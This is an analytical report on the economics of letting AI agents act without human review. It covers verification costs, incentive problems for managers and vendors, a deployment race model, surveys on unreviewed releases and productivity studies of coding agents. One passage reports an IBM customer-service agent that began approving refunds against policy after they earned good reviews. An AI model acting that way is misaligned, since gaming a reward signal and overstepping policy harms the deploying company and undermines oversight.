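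A company will automate a task if an agent costs less than a person, and will verify the work if checking costs less than it is willing to spend. These two conditions divide work into four zones:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: agents do the work and people can verify it | Runaway Risk Zone: agents can do the work, but people can't afford to verify it |
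| **A person is cheaper than an agent** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can verify it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and verifying it is too expensive |

Matching invoices to purchase orders would usually fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. A corporate strategy is more likely to fall in the Runaway Risk Zone, because an agent can write one cheaply but it may take several years to find out whether it was good. Catalini and colleagues worry that agents will do well on short-term measures, such as quarterly results, while the failure stays hidden.

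As computing gets cheaper, agents can do more tasks for less than people can, but this alone doesn't make the results easier to check. Checking could even become more expensive, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it, and agents are taking over the routine tasks on which junior staff used to learn. In the simplified version of Catalini and colleagues' model, halving people's total practice eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of checking, if wages stay the same. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The finding fits their account, but it concerns hiring and doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking work.

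Catalini and colleagues claim that companies will find it privately rational to deploy agents whose work they can't verify. Their condition for automating a task compares the cost of the agent with a person's wage and leaves out the harm the agent may do. A company that bore all of that harm would count it, as in the cost model, and would reject an agent whose expected harm exceeded its savings. The claim therefore depends on other people bearing part of the harm, or on the company failing to foresee it. If neither is true, a company that skips review may have found that review costs more than the harm it would prevent.

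### Does checking have to take human time?

The theory of Catalini and colleagues has not been tested empirically. They don't measure the costs of doing and checking work in real companies, or show that the gap between them is growing. In their core model, more computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but has no direct effect on the cost of checking it. Their conclusion that checking falls behind follows largely from this assumption, so the theory is only as convincing as the claim that checking depends on human time.

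The assumption is too strong for a lot of office work. Programmers use automated tests to check code, and a payment system can compare each invoice with its purchase order and block any that don't match. Somebody has to write the test or the rule, but running it once more costs almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues accept that checking is sometimes far easier than understanding. A mathematician can confirm a proof is correct without knowing how the AI found it.

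AI can also do some of the checking far more cheaply than people, as the comparison of legal invoice reviews showed. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in an extension of their model but warn that an AI checker may miss the same problems as the agent it checks.

A checker can miss many more errors if it shares the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its payments, and a checker misses one error in ten. If it is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 0.2% of payments go out with errors. If half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and 1.1% of payments go out with errors. The *Bank-World* tests give some reason to expect shared misunderstandings, since all four models made the same mistake with the processing fees on refunds. Even a checker built on another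 company's model might well have approved those refunds.

Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for correlated errors is large, but they have no estimate of it. Companies could measure it by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many an AI checker and a person each catch. Until there are more such results, it seems reasonable to use AI checkers to reduce human review, but not to replace it for actions that could do serious damage.

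The theory also ties the cost of verification too closely to feedback delay. A supplier may take months to complain about an underpayment, but a clerk can find the mistake today by comparing two documents. Catalini and colleagues argue that verifiers remain responsible until the outcome is known, so a company must pay them for that risk as well as for their time. This makes sense for an outside auditor or an insurer, but it is a poor description of an employee who checks invoices.

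Checking an agent's work is most likely to keep requiring human time when nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like, as with strategy and many hiring decisions. The same applies to deciding whether a written standard is right, since a program that enforced the outdated invoice procedure would have approved the $45,000 payment every time. For routine matching and bookkeeping, the cost of checking will probably fall along with the cost of the work. The bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe is therefore plausible for some work companies might give to agents, but much less so for the routine tasks that are easiest to hand over first.

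### When people should keep the decision

The models above treat human involvement mainly as a cost. But people who make decisions also gather information, and they may stop doing so if an AI decides for them. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a company that can give a decision to an employee or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the company wants, but the employee can make an effort to learn more about the options.

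The model builds on earlier work by the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (the practical ability to get one's choice carried out). According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they showed that subordinates have less reason to gather information if an informed superior may overrule them. An employee whom an AI can overrule is in a similar position.

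Suppose an agent settles 85% of supplier disputes correctly. A manager who only reads the file gets 75% right, but one who also phones the supplier gets 92% right. If the agent has the final say, the manager has little reason to phone, and the company gets 85% right. Giving the manager the final say provides a reason to phone, which raises the figure to 92%. The company should therefore leave the decision with the manager if the extra seven percentage points are worth more than the manager's time, even though the agent is better at judging the file.

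Athey and colleagues find that a company that needs employees to put effort into decisions should be more willing to leave authority with them, and may also want to spend less on making the AI reliable. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) explains that people pay less attention when an AI is almost always right. An AI that makes bad decisions often enough can keep them alert. In Athey and colleagues' model, a company should sometimes choose a biased AI, because employees who dislike its recommendations will work harder to make a case against them.

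Making an invoice agent worse on purpose to motivate employees to gather information would be strange, and the argument for it has become weaker for routine work since 2020. Current agents can search records and email suppliers themselves, so less of the information depends on an employee's effort, and a clerk who checks whether two amounts match has little to discover. Companies can also motivate people in other ways, such as rewarding reviewers for the errors they find. The argument is strongest where important facts are outside the company's systems and people have to find them, as in negotiations, hiring and disputes with customers.

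Giving a manager final approval may not preserve the incentive. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI that supports decisions. It argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. A manager who picks from three suppliers on an agent's shortlist has not decided which suppliers to leave out. To keep that decision with the manager, the company has to show the manager which suppliers the agent rejected and why, and allow enough time to look into them.

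## Who gains from granting authority early?

The cost models treat a company as a single decision-maker that pays for review and bears the harm from errors, but in a real company the two often fall on different people. If a support manager lets an agent issue refunds without approval, the queue shrinks within a week and the manager gets the credit, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed until finance closes its books. Executives, staff and vendors can all gain from giving agents authority before the controls are ready, even when the company as a whole loses.

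### Executives

Executives have to show investors and boards that their spending on AI is paying off. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026*, an opinion piece, describes companies losing patience and pushing for faster returns after years of hype. Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report, reports that Alfredo Hickman, head of security at Obsidian Security, compares the mood to a gold rush. Both accounts rely on the impressions of people who follow the industry rather than on measurements.

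Some executives announce savings that prove hard to keep. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

Staff cuts from AI have also been less common than expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts in the coming year still rose to 39%, slightly more than the 37% who credit AI with any contribution to EBIT.

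A company that cuts staff before an agent can replace them has fewer people left to approve the agent's actions. In the cost model of approval, this raises the review cost, so more autonomy looks worthwhile even though the agent is no more reliable. With an expected harm of $1.60 per unreviewed action, raising the review cost from $2 to $3 moves the best level of autonomy from 8% to 29%. Even with the added autonomy, the company's cost per action rises from $1.98 to $2.80.

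Few companies verify the gains before they commit more money. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that only 10% of companies had calculated the return on their AI infrastructure and had their finance team review the figure, yet 63% planned to add or replace a platform within a year. The survey covers computing infrastructure rather than agents, but largely the same executives approve both.

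Executives may also see fewer of the agents' mistakes. In a survey of 2,501 people by Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools, 81% of chief executives trusted AI-driven software delivery, compared with 50% of directors of quality assurance (summarised in Welsh, 2026). In another survey, by the data-protection vendor Veeam, chief executives were far more confident than their security and technology chiefs that the company knew of every AI system in use (Help Net Security, *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed*, 2026). The people who check the systems could be too pessimistic, but they are closer to the evidence.

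### Managers and staff

Executives pass the pressure on through targets, performance reviews and rankings. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. He also wrote that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work.

Uber ranked its software engineers by how much they used AI tools. The company spent its whole 2026 AI budget within months, according to 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Fortune report. An engineer can climb such a ranking by running agents more, whether or not the work is useful. Agents that stop for approval do less while their users are away, so engineers who want to rank higher have a reason to switch approval off.

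Staff can feel this pressure without an order from management. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, at an American technology company that did not require its employees to use AI. The employees still took on more tasks and worked faster and longer after adopting it.

The same article covers a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track engineering work. On average, engineers merged 27.2% more packages of code into existing projects, but also submitted 19.6% more work outside their normal hours. Multitudes did not establish that AI caused either change, though its interviews pointed to pressure to get more done. Engineers under that pressure have good reason to approve an agent's actions quickly.

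### Why rewards for output reduce care

Companies can count what an agent produces far more easily than they can judge how carefully someone set its limits. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that combine a task the employer can measure with one it can't. In one of its examples, a factory worker has to produce goods and look after a machine, and may neglect or abuse the machine if pay depends only on the number of goods.

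In their model, people will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and divide those hours as the employer asks. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If the employer rewards output, an hour spent on output pays more than an hour spent on care and is no more tiring, so the worker spends every hour on output. If the job is worth nothing without some care, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure output perfectly.

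Suppose the manager of a support team has ten hours a week to spend on its agent. Each hour spent clearing obstacles lets the agent close 30 more tickets, each worth $5 to the company. Reviewing the agent's permissions closes no tickets, but the first hour of review prevents an expected loss of $600, the second $300 and the third $120. The manager gets a bonus of 50 cents for each ticket closed.

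| Hours on permissions | Value of extra tickets | Loss prevented | Company's gain before the bonus | Manager's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 | $150 |
| 1 | $1,350 | $600 | $1,950 | $135 |
| 2 | $1,200 | $900 | $2,100 | $120 |
| 3 | $1,050 | $1,020 | $2,070 | $105 |

The company does best when the manager spends two hours reviewing permissions, but the manager earns most by spending none. Halving the bonus doesn't help, because the manager still earns something for tickets and nothing for reviewing permissions. On a fixed salary, the manager has no reason to refuse a request to spend two hours on the review.

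The result is this stark because output and care compete for exactly the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward for output when they compete only partly. In simplified notation, it is:

reward for output = (*V* − *kW*) / (1 + *R*)

*V* is what one more hour on output is worth to the company, *W* is what one more hour on care is worth, and *k* is the hours of care that each extra hour on output displaces. *R* is larger when the measure of output is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. If *V* is $150, *W* is $300 and each hour on output displaces 12 minutes of care, the numerator is $90. If it displaces 30 minutes, the numerator is zero, so the company should not reward output.

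Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with evidence on how companies pay people. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit, while franchisees, who own the business and benefit from its long-term value, kept at least 90% of sales. This evidence does not directly concern software permissions, which many managers will review out of professional pride or fear of a scandal. Software development shows a pattern that the theory would predict. Google's DORA research team found that greater use of AI was associated with higher individual effectiveness but also with more changes that developers had to withdraw or repair after release. More code or harder projects could produce the same pattern.

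A company could reward managers for care, but counting the permissions they review mainly encourages quick reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies look better. A company can give the measurable work to one person and the hard-to-measure work to another, roughly as happens when the security department sets an agent's permissions and the support manager runs the queue. It can also restrict what people may do when it can't reward them for doing it well, for example by taking away the manager's right to extend the agent's access. In the Veeam survey, respondents were more confident of spotting a misbehaving agent when the security chief was responsible than when several groups shared the job without a clear lead.

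An agent can develop the same problem itself, even though it has no hours to divide and doesn't get tired. Știrile ProTV describes how IBM discovered a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds against company policy after such refunds brought positive reviews. The agent had a signal for pleasing customers and apparently no equally strong one for following the policy.

### Vendors

Vendors gain when companies use agents more, and some pricing means vendors lose revenue when a person steps in. When Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its agent Fin in 2023, it charged $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolved. This pricing appeals to buyers because they don't pay for failures, but the vendor earns nothing when the agent passes a case to a person.

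Suppose a vendor charges $1 per resolved case, and 500 of a company's cases each month are doubtful. Staff can handle them for $5 each, or $2,500 in total. If the agent answers them all and gets half wrong, and each mistake costs $20, the company loses $5,000 and pays the vendor $500. The company would save $3,000 by having the agent hand the doubtful cases to staff, but the vendor would lose $500 in fees.

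The definition of a resolved case therefore matters. Intercom has counted conversations as resolved when customers leave without asking for more help, which can include customers who gave up. A buyer can reduce the problem by refusing to pay for cases that customers reopen, or by setting its own rules for handing over cases. The vendor also has some reason to avoid expensive mistakes, at least those the buyer will notice, because it wants the buyer to renew the contract.

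Default settings create a similar conflict. An agent that lacks a permission it needs during a trial fails in front of the buyer, while an unnecessary permission usually causes no visible trouble, so the vendor has reason to request broad access at the start. Not all vendors do this. By default, Anthropic's coding agent can read a project's files without asking but needs the user's approval to edit them. Still, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company in a VentureBeat survey used three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies didn't trust vendors' security and permission controls and wanted to impose their own.

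### A race between two companies

Competition can push companies to deploy early even if both would rather wait. Suppose companies A and B sell the same service, and each has an agent that could work alone now but whose controls need six more months. Errors from deploying now would cost each company $2 million on average. A company that deploys alone can cut its prices and win customers who bring in $1 million, while its rival loses $4 million. If both deploy, their price cuts cancel out and each bears the cost of its errors. The table gives each company's result in millions of dollars, compared with both waiting.

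| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: −1 |
| **A deploys early** | A: −1, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too. If A is sure that B will deploy, A should deploy and lose $2 million rather than wait and lose $4 million. If A is unsure but thinks the chance that B will deploy early is above one in three, A does better on average by deploying early. B reasons the same way, so both may deploy and lose $2 million each because each feared that the other might.

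Beliefs about rivals therefore matter as much as what the rivals do. Most Brazilian managers in Avanade's survey said their company publicly exaggerates its maturity in AI. In this game, such exaggeration, or a vendor's claim that all of a company's competitors already have autonomous agents, can start a race that neither company wanted.

The outcome changes if the company that deploys alone gains $3 million from new customers instead of $1 million, because it then has a net gain even after paying for its errors. Each company does better by deploying early whatever the other does, so a rival's credible promise to wait would not change its decision.

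Customers and regulators can stop the race by making errors more expensive. Once errors cost more than $4 million, waiting is the better choice even if the rival has already deployed. Customers who leave after a bad mistake also reduce what a company gains by deploying first. The race is most likely to stop where customers can recognise errors and switch suppliers, or where a regulator can impose a fine that exceeds the savings. It is less likely to stop where the harm falls on people who are not customers.

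Many companies deploy AI agents despite being poorly prepared. Express Computer's *86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents; but just 34% trust them* reports on a survey by Forrester Consulting for the software vendor Boomi. Among the quarter of companies least ready to run agents, 77% were moving them into production, at an average added cost of $2.1 million from fines, lost customers, downtime and rework. Boomi sells software meant to improve readiness, and the figure leaves out any gains from moving early, so it doesn't show that these companies made a mistake.

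### The pressures against early authority

Security departments probably do more than any other part of a company to slow the use of agents. Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reports that the security chief has replaced the finance chief as the biggest obstacle to wider use of agents. Only 15% of the IT leaders it surveyed called budget a meaningful challenge. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that 52% of the 919 senior leaders in a Dynatrace survey named security, privacy or compliance as a barrier. They also said people still verified about seven in ten of their agents' decisions. Jitterbit markets "accountable AI" and Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so both profit from these worries, but Forrester also found that 49% of security decision-makers named agents as a concern.

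Companies are most cautious about giving agents their most important work. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone, and another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025).

Regulated companies also have to justify an agent's actions to auditors. Forrester calls the cost of logging and defending every autonomous action a "trust tax" and considers it currently too high. Even Bank of New York, which Forrester places well ahead of most regulated companies, has not yet gained the full value of agents. In the Veeam survey, many executives said the EU AI Act had changed how they invest. Under the act, companies can be fined for using high-risk systems without the required oversight and records. The EU has since postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027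 and August 2028, which weakens the immediate pressure.

Customers, especially other companies, can demand assurance too. In Jitterbit's survey, 47% of respondents ranked accountability, including security and the ability to audit, first when evaluating new AI tools. A vendor that sells to such buyers can lose a contract by giving its own agents too much authority.

Token costs slow companies down in a different way. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and model providers commonly charge by the number that a model reads and writes. About 20% of respondents in McKinsey's survey said operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of AI. In the VentureBeat survey that Plumb covers, 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. High bills give a company a reason to run fewer agents, but not to restrict what the remaining ones can access.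 They can also discourage a company from adding controls, since a second model that checks the first one's work uses tokens too.

### Releases without human review

VentureBeat has asked technical leaders about giving AI agents the authority to release changes to live systems without a person's approval. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes 573 respondents across five separate surveys in June 2026, but the questions about unreviewed releases went to only 157 people.

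*Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports that 66% of the 157 respondents worked at companies that already allowed some releases without human review or were building systems to do so within a year. Only 5% fully trusted the automated evaluations that would have to approve those releases. Half had already released an agent that passed the company's tests and then failed a customer, according to the Machine Learning Times reprint of the findings.

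VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that full trust in automated evaluations nearly tripled by July, although failures affecting customers were about as common as before. Companies that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to remove human review. They may use agents more, which would give them both more failures and more to gain from autonomy.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Among all 140 August respondents, including those without autonomous agents, 47% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. This is the fairer figure to compare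 with June's 66% if that also covers all respondents.

VentureBeat surveyed a different, self-selected group each month, so some of the fall may come from changes in who answered. But the share also fell from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on buying AI, which suggests that the growing number of buyers in the sample doesn't explain it. The data don't show why companies became more cautious, and their spending plans hardly changed. In August, 30% expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July.

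## Do agents raise output when researchers measure it?

How much a company gains from giving agents authority early depends on how much more it gets done with them. The best evidence comes from software, where companies use agents most and everyday tools record the work. Most recent studies find that programmers with agents produce considerably more code, but the amount of finished software grows much less. Very little good evidence exists for other kinds of work.

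Researchers can measure programmers' output by counting commits, pull requests and releases. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request asks colleagues to review finished work and merge it into the project's main version, which the team periodically packages as a release for people to install. These counts can rise without anyone getting more done. Agents often write longer code than a person would for the same job, and a programmer can split one change into several pull requests.

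### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and timing them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they regularly worked on. METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent.

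Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

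The setting made it hard for AI to help. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence that five contributed, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The tools are now well over a year old, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about today's agents.

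The developers' misjudgement may be a more lasting problem, because better tools don't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without them. A company that relied on these developers' estimates would have recorded a saving that didn't exist.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much.

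The main problem with a trial like this is that it randomly assigns some tasks to be done without AI, and by late 2025 many developers were unwilling to accept that. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

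Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, reducing the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps three of the five quick tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours by hand and 54 with AI, so the measured saving is 23%. If the developer keeps out all five, the measured saving is zero. The measured average saving also falls when the developers who benefit most refuse to take part.

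Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will shorten. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly held back tasks of this kind, METR's figures are too low.

Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves them time. Those in the first trial thought AI had made them faster when it hadn't, and some people may find the work less tiring with an agent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Agents also make time harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while they wait. A task might take two hours from start to finish but need only 20 minutes of the developer's attention.

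### What people say about their own work

Surveys are easier to run, and they give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

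AI can raise speed more than value because it changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of two weeks, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project, and without AI the researcher would never have built it. A company should therefore ask its staff how much value AI adds, although they find this harder to answer than a question about speed.

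There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

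Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured time instead of value, so both results could be right. Subtracting the trial's gap of about 40 percentage points between estimated and measured speedup would not correct the survey, because that gap comes from 16 people using older tools.

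METR has since spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining the effect of AI on the whole organisation, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

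METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Most companies should probably expect less acceleration than an AI laboratory, which has early access to its own best models and staff who know them very well.

### More merged code at Microsoft

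Researchers can measure the effect of agents without asking anyone to give up AI by comparing people who adopt agents with similar people who don't. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) did this at Microsoft, which gave engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They counted engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 as adopters, and predicted how much code these adopters would have merged without agents, based on engineers who never used either one.

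Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the difference is within the margin of error. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

The adopters chose to use agents, so they might have merged more code even without them. To test this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, three months early, and found no effect (−1.1%). This makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than non-adopters', but it can't rule out that many adopters started busier projects in January.

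The researchers also found that the same engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. That figure is less reliable, since people may use agents most in weeks when they have a lot of easy code to write.

All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They found that the gain for Copilot CLI was about twice that for Claude Code, but they did not randomly assign the tools to engineers, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is better.

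### From more code to more software

A merged pull request is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but it still isn't what customers buy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, to see how much of the gains carried through to releases.

The researchers compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a pull request for someone to review.

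Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year who show no public sign of using AI may still use it privately. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022, and the agent users in 2025. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| What the developer produces | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
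|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of each generation of tools and report that commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three generations. Releases rise by only about 30%. These totals combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents three years later, so no single group of developers showed a 180% increase.

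The sharpest contrast, between 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, applies only to interactive agents, which a developer supervises. Demirer and colleagues have no release figure for agents that work alone, because those agents couldn't publish releases themselves. The 20% is also an average of quite different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted Copilot's agent mode or Codex. The difference may be because Claude Code is a better tool or because its early users were better programmers.

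The averages probably overstate the gain in commits that an employer would see. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged less than one a week. They rose by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20 a week. Full-time programmers are probably closer to the most active group.

Some of the increase may also come from developers adopting new tools when they are about to get busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, although Docker itself may have helped. Even if busyness explained the whole 23%, it would account for only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

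Earlier experiments support the autocomplete estimate. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in field experiments with 4,867 developers, and less experienced developers gained more.

### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Software passes through several stages, and each adds more work, much of it human, to the output of the previous one. Someone has to review the code, decide what belongs together and prepare the release. If AI speeds up only the writing, the extra code has to wait because the people handling the later stages have no more time to work on it.

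How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the stage needs both inputs in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. At higher values, plentiful code can partly make up for scarce review. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for human effort. They also estimate that, for small changes, a 1% increase in what a stage receives raises its output by about 0.75%. With these values, if the output of one stage is multiplied by *A* and people's effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

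(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If a team doubles the code it writes, *A* is 2 and the output of the next stage rises by 43%. With an elasticity of 1, that output would rise by 68%. The 43% gain then goes into the formula for the following stage, and so on until the release, five stages after the writing.

| Stages after the writing | Gain if the amount of code doubles | Gain if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
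| 1 | 43% | 59% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 (the release) | 8% | 9% |

Once the amount of code has doubled, writing even more adds almost nothing to the final stage. If the team also doubled the human effort at every later stage, releases would double too, but the company would have to pay for the extra work.

In the model, a tool that helps only with writing code can't raise releases by more than 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, which suggests they also helped with later work, such as summarising changes for reviewers. A company that already has plenty of code would therefore gain more from an agent that makes review or testing easier than from one that writes code faster.

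The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit the five autocomplete results after the first stage, and assumed both stay the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylised, and it holds human effort fixed, while a real team can move people from writing to reviewing. The gains clearly shrink in the data, but the model is only one plausible explanation of why.

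### More apps but no more use

More releases might still not mean that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps in Google's store recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

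Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace where Demirer and colleagues could plot it. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. The data fit both explanations, and an app may take longer than three months to attract users.

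This evidence is less relevant to companies that write software for their own use. An internal invoice-matching program never appears in an app store and can save money with only five users. The result is more worrying for companies that sell apps to the public, since they earn nothing from an app that nobody opens.

### Longer reviews

Counting releases is also an imperfect measure, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms, including data from the systems where teams record tasks and mark them as done. It compares firms that adopted agents at different times.

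UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests after introducing agents. There was no statistically significant change in how quickly they completed tasks and larger product features, or in the size or complexity of the tasks. These results don't prove that the effect was zero, but the lack of a significant change in task size or complexity makes it less likely that the firms were packing more work into each task.

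Review delayed much of the extra code. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and the number of comments on each rose by 35%. With 23% more pull requests, that implies roughly two-thirds more comments in total. AI wrote 23% of all review comments, so people probably still wrote more comments than before.

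These results are the clearest sign so far that review limits the return from agents. A company could remove the delay by merging agents' code without review, but the doubling in requested changes suggests reviewers are finding real problems. Some requests may only concern style, and Chen and Stratton's figures don't show how much damage the code would have done without review.

### More complicated code

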